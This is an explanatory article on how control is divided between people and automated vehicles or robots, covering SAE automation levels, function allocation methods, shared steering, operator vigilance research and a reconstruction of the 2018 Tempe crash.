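# Dividing control between humans and automated vehicles or robots: oversight, functional safety and cybersecurity

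## Roles, terms and standards in automated vehicles and robots

Automated vehicles and robots steer, brake, lift and weld without a person's hand on the controls, but nearly all of them still depend on people. A driver supervises an assisted car, a technician in an operations centre advises a driverless taxi that has got stuck, and a factory worker loads parts next to a robot arm. Dividing control means deciding which tasks the person does and which the machine does, then showing that the arrangement is safe. This work draws on human factors research, which studies what people can reliably notice and do, and on two engineering disciplines that developed separately, functional safety, which deals with malfunctions, and cybersecurity, which deals with attackers.

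A car is driving itself along a motorway while the person in the driver's seat reads. The manufacturer designed the system for motorways with clear lane markings, but a road crew ahead has closed a lane with cones and laid temporary yellow lines across the white ones. The cameras detect the cones, the software classes the stretch as outside the conditions it can handle, and the car sounds a chime to tell the person to drive. For some seconds the car is still steering while the person looks up, makes sense of the yellow lines and takes the wheel. If the car clips a barrier in those seconds, it is far from obvious whether to hold the person responsible for reacting slowly, the manufacturer for a late warning, or the road crew for confusing markings.

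### Control, authority and responsibility

In ordinary speech, "control" of a car covers perceiving, deciding, acting and taking the blame. In *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known in the industry as J3016, the US-based association of vehicle engineers SAE International lists "control" as a deprecated term because lawyers, engineers and the public mean different things by it. The word is still useful in a narrow sense, where it means issuing the moment-to-moment commands that move the machine. Authority is what a person or machine may command or override. Responsibility is having to answer for the outcome, morally or legally.

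The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles show how far control, authority and responsibility can be separated. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) provides for an "on-board operator", who may switch the driving system on or off, order it to stop, and confirm a manoeuvre that it proposes while the vehicle stands still. After a safety stop, the operator may also have the vehicle move to a better place at no more than 6 km/h. The operator may not drive, and so has a good deal of authority but no control over the steering. Automatic emergency braking is nearly the reverse, since the machine briefly acts without the driver's instruction, yet the driver remains the driver throughout. A machine can have both control and authority but cannot be held accountable, so a person or company must always be responsible.

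Most arrangements in use are forms of supervisory control, a term the engineer Thomas Sheridan did much to establish. A computer runs the fast control loop between sensors and actuators, while a person supervises it. Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into planning the task, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when needed and learning from the result. A driver watching a lane-centring system and a technician overseeing several warehouse robots are both supervisors in this sense, but the driver may have a second or two to intervene and the technician perhaps minutes.

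"Human–machine teaming" is a more ambitious idea. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a partnership in which people and machines pursue a shared objective through interaction and communication. This depends largely on what the paper calls a shared mental model, which covers both the task (its goals and the steps towards them) and the team (who does what, and what each can expect of the other). At the roadworks, the task part would include the fact that the lane closes in 300 metres, and the team part would include the fact that the car is still steering. A driver who wrongly believed that the car was steering would have a faulty model of the team, even if their model of the task was correct. Teaming also usually implies that roles can shift during the work, whereas a supervisor's role in the classic picture is fixed.

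Chen and colleagues state as a premise, without testing it, that machines must become effective teammates instead of mere tools. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued for years that a computer is a tool, however capable. He thinks the teammate metaphor leads designers to imitate people when they should exploit what computers do differently, and that it obscures the fact that only people bear responsibility. The usual reply is that teaming describes coordination, not moral standing. Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues made this argument in a 2004 article on automation as a "team player". They argued that partners in joint work need to be able to predict and redirect one another and maintain a common understanding of the situation, and that designers can build for each of these without pretending that the machine has a stake in the outcome.

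The reply is a good one, but it doesn't resolve Shneiderman's worry about responsibility. If a system moves tasks back and forth according to its own estimate of a person's workload, accident investigators need a record of who held which task at which moment. This is easy to establish when the division of work is fixed, but when it shifts, the designer has to make sure the system keeps a record.

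### The SAE levels

For road vehicles, J3016 defines a few terms and uses them to sort driving automation into six levels according to what the person has to do.

The "dynamic driving task", or driving task for short, covers everything done in real time to operate the vehicle. It excludes choosing the destination and route. The European Commission divides the task into operational functions, such as holding a lane or braking for a hazard, which happen on a scale of milliseconds, and tactical functions, such as choosing a lane or a gap, which happen on a scale of seconds. Watching the road and responding to what appears there is the part of the task that matters most for telling the levels of automation apart.

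The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers designed the system, such as road type, weather, time of day and the presence of lane markings. The fallback is the required response when the system fails or the vehicle leaves that domain. Either a person continues driving, or a person or an automated system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which the Commission defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. An automated driving system (ADS) is one that performs the entire driving task while active, and only systems at Levels 3 to 5 qualify.

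| Level | What the system does | What the person does | At the roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained, though it may warn or brake for a moment | Drives | The driver steers through |
| 1 | Steers or manages speed | Does the rest and supervises | The driver steers through, adjusting speed or lane as needed |
| 2 | Steers and manages speed | Supervises constantly and steps in, alert or no alert | The driver must spot the cones even if the car does not react |
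| 3 | Performs the whole driving task within its ODD | Need not watch the road, but must drive after an alert or an evident malfunction | The car requests a takeover and the person drives |
| 4 | Performs the whole task within its ODD, and the fallback | Rides as a passenger, or is not there at all | The car copes, seeks advice or stops safely |
| 5 | Performs the whole task and the fallback wherever people can drive | Rides as a passenger | The car drives through |

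The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 causes the most trouble. Interviewed for *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (Brooke and Visnic, 2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, said bluntly that the "Level 2-Plus" used in marketing does not exist. If a system usually drives properly but sometimes doesn't, so that the person has to keep paying attention, it is not an automated driving system. Her example was General Motors' Super Cruise, which steers hands-free on mapped roads but at the time did not guarantee a warning whenever something went wrong. It was therefore Level 2, which is why the car used a camera to check that the driver was looking ahead.

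When something fails, a Level 4 system must always perform the fallback itself, whereas a Level 3 system may need a person to do it. Wendling pointed out that a Level 3 car may well be able to pull over by itself if there is a hard shoulder, but may not manage on a bridge without one. She added that a Level 3 system cannot sensibly hand an urgent situation to a person who was reading, so it has to deal with whatever is time-critical before handing over.

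A vehicle's automation level can depend on what remote staff do. In Wendling's example, a driverless vehicle comes up behind a double-parked car and can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. If someone in the operations centre steers it round using a joystick and the vehicle's cameras, that is remote driving, and she classed the vehicle as Level 3. If the same person sends an instruction and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance, and the vehicle is Level 4. The two would look identical to a pedestrian, but the safety argument is very different because only remote driving needs a video and control link good enough to steer by. Remote assistance has since become an occupation with its own training needs, and AVSC (2026), an industry consortium under SAE's affiliate for such programmes, has published a voluntary baseline for training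 and assessing remote assistants.

A level records what the designers intended, not how well the vehicle drives, so a poor Level 4 vehicle could crash more often than a good Level 2 one. The standards retailer Nimonik lists a September 2026 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), which rewords the short descriptions of the levels but keeps this principle. A "role" is what the design expects a person to do, whether or not they do it, so a driver who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control is still the driver. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can be at Level 2 in town and Level 3 on the motorway.

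SAE states that J3016 is not a safety standard. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) that a Level 2 or Level 3 car might be safe, but one that does only the minimum the definitions require probably is not. That seems right, and a recent crash illustrates why. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that in October 2025 a Changan car in driver-assistance mode hit a broken-down semi-trailer on an expressway in Jiangxi Province, killing a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. The design relied on the driver to watch the road, but its label was no evidence that the driver would do so.

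### The people around a robot

Industry has no scheme for robots as widely known as the SAE levels for vehicles, and robots involve more human roles. An *operator* starts, stops and directs the robot, and may load parts or guide the arm by hand. A *remote supervisor* watches one or more machines from elsewhere, sends them goals and clears them when they are stuck, much as a remote assistant does for a driverless taxi. A *bystander* has no task involving the robot and may have no training and no idea what it will do next, such as a visitor on a factory floor or a pedestrian who shares a pavement with a delivery robot. Writing on human–robot interaction in 2003, Jean Scholtz already treated the bystander as a separate role to design for. A safety argument that relies on an operator pressing the stop button does not cover a bystander who does not know the button exists.

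An *integrator* is a firm that takes a robot maker's arm, mounts it, fits a gripper or a welding torch, arranges the fences and sensors, and writes the program. Much of the danger comes from these choices, since even a gentle arm can injure someone if it holds a knife. The integrator therefore has to assess the risks of the finished installation and decide where people may stand and what they may do there. The car industry has no real equivalent, as a carmaker normally both builds the vehicle and decides the driver's role.

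### Faults, inadequate designs and attackers

Suppose an automated car fails to brake for a stopped lorry. A short circuit in the brake controller may have blocked the command. This would be a failure of functional safety, which the European Commission defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctions. Alternatively, every component may have worked as specified, but the software misidentified the back of the lorry as an overhead sign. Engineers call the absence of unreasonable risk from this kind of error the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), and the Commission's 2022 text includes a closely related concept called "operational safety". Or somebody may have broken into the vehicle's internal network and blocked the braking message. This would be a failure of cybersecurity, the protection of the vehicle and its functions against deliberate threats.

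SOTIF also covers foreseeable misuse. In the Jiangxi crash, the car failed to detect the trailer, and the official investigation named the driver's over-reliance and distraction as primary causes. Both the missed detection and the driver's inattention fall under SOTIF, so a manufacturer cannot dismiss the inattention by pointing out that the manual told drivers to watch the road.

How well a driver can back up automatic braking depends heavily on why it fails. Many electrical faults trip a diagnostic and light a warning lamp. A system that misreads a lorry detects no fault, so the driver gets no warning and has to notice the problem unaided. An attacker can suppress both the braking and the warning, and choose the most dangerous moment to do so. Engineers can estimate failure rates for random faults, but an attacker's choices have no such rate, so hazards and threats are rated by different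 methods.

Definitions of "unreasonable risk" differ. The European Commission treats risk as unreasonable when it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service within the operational design domain (ODD). ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines it as risk that society's moral ideas would not accept in the context. Two teams could therefore analyse the same vehicle with equal care and disagree on whether it passes.

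The next table lists the main documents for each cause, in the editions current in mid-2025. Committees revise them every few years, so project teams should confirm the edition in the publisher's catalogue before relying on it.

| Cause of harm | Road vehicles | Machinery and industrial robots |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | ISO 26262:2018 | ISO 13849-1:2023; IEC 62061:2021 |
| Inadequate design or foreseeable misuse | ISO 21448:2022 | No direct counterpart; ISO 12100:2010 (general risk assessment) and ISO 10218-1 and -2:2025 (industrial robots) cover much of it |
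| Attacker | ISO/SAE 21434:2021; UN Regulation No. 155 | IEC 62443 series; IEC TS 63074:2023 |

The right-hand column has a gap because machinery and car engineers have approached hazards differently. Machinery engineers have long assessed all of a machine's hazards together, whatever their cause, before deciding how reliable each protective function must be. Car engineers started with electronic faults and had to add a separate standard when cameras and software began to produce errors even when no component had failed.

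The ISO counterpart of J3016 is *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which ISO has marked for revision. Until ISO publishes a new edition, a contract that cites the ISO text will rely on a slightly different document from one that cites SAE's September 2026 edition.

Most of these standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. UN Regulation No. 155 is an exception because countries that apply it require carmakers to meet it before they approve a vehicle type. Binding rules for automated driving are now arriving too. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reports that regulators approved the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports the final text of GB 44721-2026, China's first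 mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4. City News Service reports that the standard takes effect in July 2027, six months after a companion standard for Level 2.

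## Allocating functions between people and machines

After settling on the roles, say a car that steers and a driver who supervises, a designer still has to decide which tasks belong to each. Function allocation begins with a list of everything the system must do, from holding a lane to coping with a dirty camera, and assigns each item to a person, a machine or both. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a preprint by staff at the US nuclear regulator, reviews four decades of methods for doing this. It first considers whether full automation is mandatory, for instance for safety, and whether it is achievable. The answer is rarely yes to both, so most tasks end up divided.

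### Comparing abilities

The oldest method compares what people and machines are good at. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, working on air traffic control, drew up what engineers still call the Fitts list. According to the list, people are better at detecting very faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases, and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

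For a car on a motorway, the list assigns lane-keeping and gap-keeping to the machine and roadworks to the driver. Using it as a first pass takes little effort and catches obvious mistakes, such as asking a person to hold an exact gap for three hours. Parts of it are dated because, as Dickerson and colleagues point out, software now rivals people at some tasks that once seemed uniquely human. A deeper problem is that the list treats each ability as independent. The driver can improvise at the roadworks only after following the road for a while, but loses the main reason to follow it when the machine takes over lane-keeping and gap-keeping.

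Engineers also struggled to turn the comparison into a calculation. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) quotes a 1985 passage in which Price complained that allocation methods relied on large amounts of data on human performance, calibrated to each new design. He doubted that such data would ever exist, and Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control rooms, think he was right.

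### Levels and stages

Fitts's list is used to choose between person and machine. In 1978, in their work on remotely operated undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten ways for the two to share a decision. The table applies these to a lane change, using the condensed form that later authors use.

| Level | What the computer does about a possible lane change |
|---|---|
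| 1 | Nothing; the driver decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Displays all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the driver approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the driver vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Changes lane, then informs the driver |
| 8 | Changes lane and informs the driver only on request |
| 9 | Changes lane and informs the driver only if the program rates the news as important |
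| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the driver |

These levels are unrelated to the SAE numbers, which describe the driver's role in a whole feature. The step from Level 5 to Level 6 matters a great deal for a safety argument. If the driver is looking at a phone, the car will not change lane at Level 5, but it will at Level 6.

A single scale of automation levels works poorly when a machine has several automated functions. According to a 2013 US report on flight-deck automation, cited by Jamieson and Skraaning, several airlines first defined a simple scale for their pilots. They later dropped it because pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, in combinations that don't form a ranking.

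Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens offered a partial remedy in 2000. They split each function into four stages and gave every stage its own level:

- **Acquiring information.** A night-vision camera shows the driver a pedestrian beyond the headlights.
- **Analysing it.** A collision warning works out that the gap ahead is closing too fast.
- **Deciding.** A navigation system recommends a lane.
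- **Acting.** A parking system steers into the space that the driver has picked.

*What to Automate* (2013) uses "type" for the stage and "level" for how much of that stage the machine does. A design therefore has a level for each of the four stages instead of a single number. Automatic emergency braking, for example, is highly automated at all four stages for a second or two and otherwise does not intervene.

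### The work that automation creates

In 2002 Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected to dividing tasks between people and machines with Fitts-style lists, which the title of their article compared to "abracadabra". They rejected the assumption that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the work. When a car steers itself, the driver has to learn where the system works well, check that it is on, notice when it is performing poorly and stay ready to step in. These tasks were not on the designer's original list, so nobody allocates them and they fall to the driver by default. Lisanne Bainbridge had observed in 1983 that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder.

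Defenders of levels of automation reply that a rough guide is better than none. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, David Kaber concedes that the predictions have been imprecise, but finds levels handy and wants finer-grained versions. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argues that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model can meet some of Kaber's doubts about its use in design. Jamieson and Skraaning question how handy a model can be if it predicts poorly, and they don't accept the lack of a replacement as a reason to keep it. They recall a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, even though the field's technical section had discussed them over five or six meetings.

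That is only an anecdote, and levels of automation do help a team describe what it is building. Using them to choose a design makes sense only if they predict how people perform, especially when the machine fails.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues addressed this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two "degrees" of automation. They counted automation as higher in degree if it had a higher level, came at a later stage or covered more stages. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so they ranked the conditions within each experiment and treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical), and averaged it across studies.

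| Measure | Studies | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness (grasp of what is happening and what comes next) | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked and worse performance once it stopped working. Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The workload result was borderline, and results varied widely between individual studies.

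The team also separately analysed six experiments in which the extra automation crossed from analysing information to choosing the action. The correlations were much stronger, at +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for manual recovery. The team suggests that people who still choose their own actions stay more aware of the situation, and advises keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever manual recovery matters. The −0.90 correlation deserves caution because the study-by-study values indicate that only two of the six experiments measured manual recovery.

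Tau also measures order, not size, so a designer cannot learn from it whether recovery takes one second longer or ten. Another limitation is that students were the participants in all but four of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning examined those four and found little sign of the predicted pattern. One of the four experiments, with working air traffic controllers, showed no effect on any measure.

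The same pair then tested professional operators in a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator and reported the results in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They found no support for the lumberjack effect, and situation awareness, by their measure, improved with more automation. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the effect, because a valve in the plant failed to close while the automation guiding operators through procedures kept working. They also argued that the awareness measure covered which readings mattered rather than what the readings were, and that the operators' own ratings fit the predicted pattern.

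Wickens and colleagues were defending their own model, but the objection about the valve is good. A working aid may well help people deal with a broken plant, but that is little evidence of what happens when the aid itself breaks. The gap in the evidence from experienced operators also remains, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for complex real work.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students controlled simulated air traffic. For half of them, software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left the decision to the student. For the other half, it moved one of the aircraft out of the way automatically. Both versions missed six of 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated version took an average of 12.1 seconds longer to resolve conflicts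 the software missed, although they were not significantly less likely to resolve them. That delay might be acceptable in air traffic control, but a car at 120 km/h travels 400 metres in 12 seconds.

Evidence from cars is also mixed. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some earlier studies of partly automated driving found an unsuitable workload, while others found a workload much like that of manual driving. The lumberjack effect, in which recovery gets harder as automation increases, seems believable, but the studies give no general figure for its size. A designer should assume that the effect exists and measure it in the specific vehicle or robot.

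### Designing for interdependence

Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and machines will get along, but this is hard to turn into a specification. Matthew Johnson and colleagues tried to do so in 2014 with "coactive design". Their method, interdependence analysis, breaks the work into small tasks and lists the capacities each one requires. For each capacity, the analyst notes whether a party can supply it alone, can supply it but not reliably, needs help, or cannot supply it, and whether the other party could help. Wherever help is necessary or useful, the design must let each party observe the other's state, predict its actions and direct them.

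At the roadworks, someone or something has to tell temporary lane markings from permanent ones. The car can do this unreliably, and the driver can do it well when looking. For the driver to help, the car has to display which lines it is following (observe), give notice of where it will stop steering (predict) and accept a correction at the wheel (direct). The car also needs a camera to check where the driver is looking, an estimate of whether the driver will respond, and an alert that gets a response. Fitts's list produces none of these requirements. Each requirement depends on a sensor, display or message that can fail or that an attacker can falsify, so the analysis also identifies which links need protection.

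Johnson's team won a 2013 competition for simulated disaster robots, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, using the method. This is encouraging, but the team was skilled, so the result doesn't show how much the method contributed. The wider evidence is also thin. In *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, Begum and Aqlan (2025) narrowed 149 papers to 17 for close study, and several of the allocation frameworks they describe had been tested only in simulation.

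### Matching authority to ability

An efficient allocation can still be unfair or unsafe. In 2012, Frank Flemisch and colleagues proposed a consistency rule to identify such problems. Under this rule, no party should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. Control should lie with a party that has both the ability and the authority to exercise it, and whoever has more control should carry more of the responsibility. Ability includes skill and resources such as time and information.

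Suppose a warehouse makes one supervisor responsible for collisions among 20 mobile robots. She has the authority to stop any of them, but her screen shows only one robot at a time, and a robot that turns into an aisle can reach a worker in a second and a half. She therefore lacks the ability to reliably prevent collisions, and the design breaks the rule. More training would not fix this. The warehouse can instead put a protective stop on each robot, which moves control to the machine that can react in time, and the company can take responsibility for how well the stop works.

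Designers sometimes break the rule on purpose. In HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, the car could take over completely when an emergency left the driver too little time to react. The driver still had the authority to override it, even though the driver's ability was at its lowest. Flemisch and colleagues explain that they accepted this inconsistency because the law at the time required drivers to be able to override any intervention. If designers record such an exception, later analysts can at least see that it was deliberate.

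### Changing the division during use

*What to Automate* traces many of automation's disappointments to fixed allocation, in which designers permanently divide the work between person and machine. The alternatives are adaptable systems, in which the person changes the division, for example by switching on lane-keeping for a dull stretch of road, and adaptive systems, in which the machine changes it. Dickerson and colleagues describe an adaptive assembly task in which software tracks a worker's speed and errors, passes more of the work to a robot when the worker falls behind, and returns it when the worker recovers.

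Adaptive systems seem to help on average. *Teaming With Technology* (Jessica Johnson, 2025) pooled experiments from 2000 to 2025 and reports reliably lower workload and moderate gains in performance and safety. Choosing what should trigger the adaptation is difficult, and the evidence on trust is inconsistent. In an earlier experiment, Griffiths and colleagues found that people whose trust in the automation rose were slower to step in when it failed. In the 2025 experiment, the same condition showed no such effect, and across both versions a rise in trust went with more successful recoveries. A car designed to cut back automation as trust grows, as the earlier result might suggest, would therefore be responding to an effect that may not exist.

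An adaptive system also requires the person to keep track of the current division of control. Flemisch and colleagues distinguish two ways of losing track: a control deficit, in which neither the driver nor the car steers because each has left it to the other, and a control surplus, in which both try to steer. The deficit is more dangerous. HAVEit guarded against it by keeping the car in control until there were clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel together with force on the wheel or a pedal. With an adaptable system, the person makes the change and so normally knows about it, which is a good reason to prefer such a system for safety-critical tasks unless the person has no time to act.

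### Taking turns or steering together

All these schemes can work by *traded* control, in which the person and the machine take turns. In *shared* or blended control, both act at once. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give the simplest formula for blending two steering commands:

u = λ·u_h + (1 − λ)·u_c

Here u_h is the driver's command, u_c is the computer's, and λ is the driver's share, between 0 and 1. Suppose the driver steers 10 degrees left to avoid debris while the computer, which has not detected the debris, steers 5 degrees right to stay in lane. With λ at 0.7, the car receives 5.5 degrees left. With λ at 0.5, it receives only 2.5, and the driver may hit the debris even though they steered correctly.

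A steer-by-wire car has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, so software can mix the commands in this way without the driver feeling it. With a force-feedback wheel, by contrast, the driver and a motor both turn the same steering wheel, whose position steers the car. The driver feels the motor pushing back towards the lane and can push harder. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which this continuous feedback outperformed switching between manual and supervisory control, and others in which it reduced workload and distraction.

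The force-feedback design also makes it easier to protect the driver's control from faults and attacks. If a fault or an attacker sets λ to zero in the mixing design, the driver's steering has no effect. With a shared wheel, engineers can fit a motor too weak to overpower an adult, so the driver's control doesn't depend on software. However, the driver must be holding the wheel, so the design can't be used for hands-free driving.

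### Allocating a motorway feature

For example, a sensible first allocation across the four stages might look like this for a hands-free Level 2 motorway feature with a top speed of 120 km/h.

| Stage | Car | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire | Tracks lane lines and vehicles by camera and radar | Watches the road for anything unusual |
| Analyse | Classifies objects and predicts their paths | Judges whether the car has missed something |
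| Decide | Sets speed and gap; suggests lane changes | Approves lane changes; decides when to step in |
| Act | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Overrides by wheel or pedal |

Every allocation in the table looks reasonable. Fitts would have recognised the split, and lane changes stay at Level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so an inattentive driver cannot approve one by doing nothing. The problem is that at the analysis stage the driver must judge whether the car has missed something. This is new work of the kind Dekker and Woods described, and the designer needs to check whether anyone can do it in time.

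Imagine a stationary lorry ahead. Suppose that the car normally starts braking for such an obstacle at a distance d of 120 metres. Until then, a driver has no way to tell from the car's behaviour whether it has detected the lorry. If the car does not brake, the time left before the driver must be braking hard is

t = (d − v²/2a) / v

where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. At 120 km/h (33.3 metres per second) and a firm 6 metres per second squared, stopping takes about 93 metres. That leaves 27 metres, or 0.8 seconds, in which to notice that nothing is happening, conclude that the car has missed the lorry and press the pedal. Surprised drivers commonly need longer than that merely to reach the brake. A driver could brake earlier for every obstacle, without waiting to see what the car does, but would then be doing the job that the feature was supposed to take over.

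The driver has the authority to brake and, at Level 2, the duty to supervise, but a driver who waits for the car to act cannot stop in time. This breaks the consistency rule even if the driver is always attentive. The car cannot supervise itself either, because software that has not detected a lorry cannot report that it missed it.

The designer can cap the speed at 90 km/h, which cuts the stopping distance to 52 metres and raises the margin to 2.7 seconds. Starting to brake at 180 metres instead of 120 gives about 2.6 seconds at the original speed, if the sensors have enough range. A display of detected obstacles would let the driver notice the omission sooner, but the driver would have to look away from the road to check it. Alternatively, the designer can give the task to a separate emergency braking system and not rely on the driver in this scenario. That system would need its own sensor,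 since a second program using the same camera could miss the same lorry.

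## Keeping a human supervisor attentive

In the stationary lorry example, even a fully attentive driver had only 0.8 seconds to step in. Most hazards leave more time, and Level 2 designs rely on the driver to use that time to intervene. So the driver must still be watching the road after an hour in which the car has made no mistakes.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why it is hard to keep a human supervisor attentive in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before cars could steer themselves. The paper is mainly about industrial process plants. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators are usually left to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong.

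Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. Experienced operators bring a process to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct. An expert who has spent months only watching may therefore perform like a novice. Operators also usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than in normal operation.

The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over gets no such preparation.

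Limiting the operator to monitoring does not solve the problem. Bainbridge argued, citing earlier experiments, that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect abnormal conditions instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

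Even an operator who never got tired would struggle to check the computer's decisions. The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and considers more factors, so the operator can't verify each decision in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

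Some of this applies less to cars. Drivers still practise on roads where the system is off, and watching a motorway is less monotonous than watching a row of dials. However, a driver rarely has the several minutes that a plant operator may have to work out what is happening. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. A lane-centring system might steer against the pull of a slowly deflating tyre, so the driver would feel the problem only once the system reached its limit.

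The usual remedies can also backfire. Bainbridge described solutions that make a problem worse, and *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies this idea to human factors engineering, which relies on training, procedures, design and automation. An attention alarm would be an example if drivers began to wait for it before looking up.

### How supervision fails

The half-hour limit on sustained attention comes from Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s. People watched a pointer step round a blank dial and reported the occasional double step. Their detection rate fell by roughly 10 to 15% in the first half hour, then more slowly, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's observers still caught most of the signals, so it is too strong to call sustained attention beyond half an hour "impossible", but a safety argument usually needs a much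 higher detection rate.

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. A driver may follow a wrong instruction, such as a navigation prompt into a closed road, or may fail to brake because no warning has sounded. A driver can also lose situation awareness. A driver who looks up from a phone can see the car in front at once but does not know that a van further ahead has been braking on and off for the past 20 seconds.

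A driver can avoid all these problems and still crash because of a wrong expectation. Trent Victor and colleagues demonstrated this in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Each participant supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes while following another car. The lead car then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the participant had to intervene.

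Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's duties did not prevent these crashes. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they needed to act.

With 76 drivers, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%. It also comes from one staged conflict on a closed track, where some drivers may have assumed that the experimenters would keep them safe. Designers therefore can't use the study to estimate how often drivers crash on real roads, but it does show that a driver could appear fully attentive to a camera right up to the impact.

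Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel does not appear to fix this. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021) found that drivers responded no earlier when they had to hold the wheel. The only drivers who crashed were those who reported high trust that the automation would avoid the object.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a recent simulator experiment, found that drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and with less time left before a collision, when using hands-off automation than when driving manually. Most manual drivers acted before a hazard fully developed, while supervising drivers tended to react afterwards. The researchers say one isolated difference in when drivers first looked at a hazard may be due to chance. Supervising drivers may therefore see a hazard about as early as manual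 drivers do, but wait to find out whether the car will deal with it.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph (72 km/h) limit, away from any crosswalk. Uber employed a safety driver to watch the road and intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and its inward-facing camera.

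| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle"; predicts that she is stationary or moving along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
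| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

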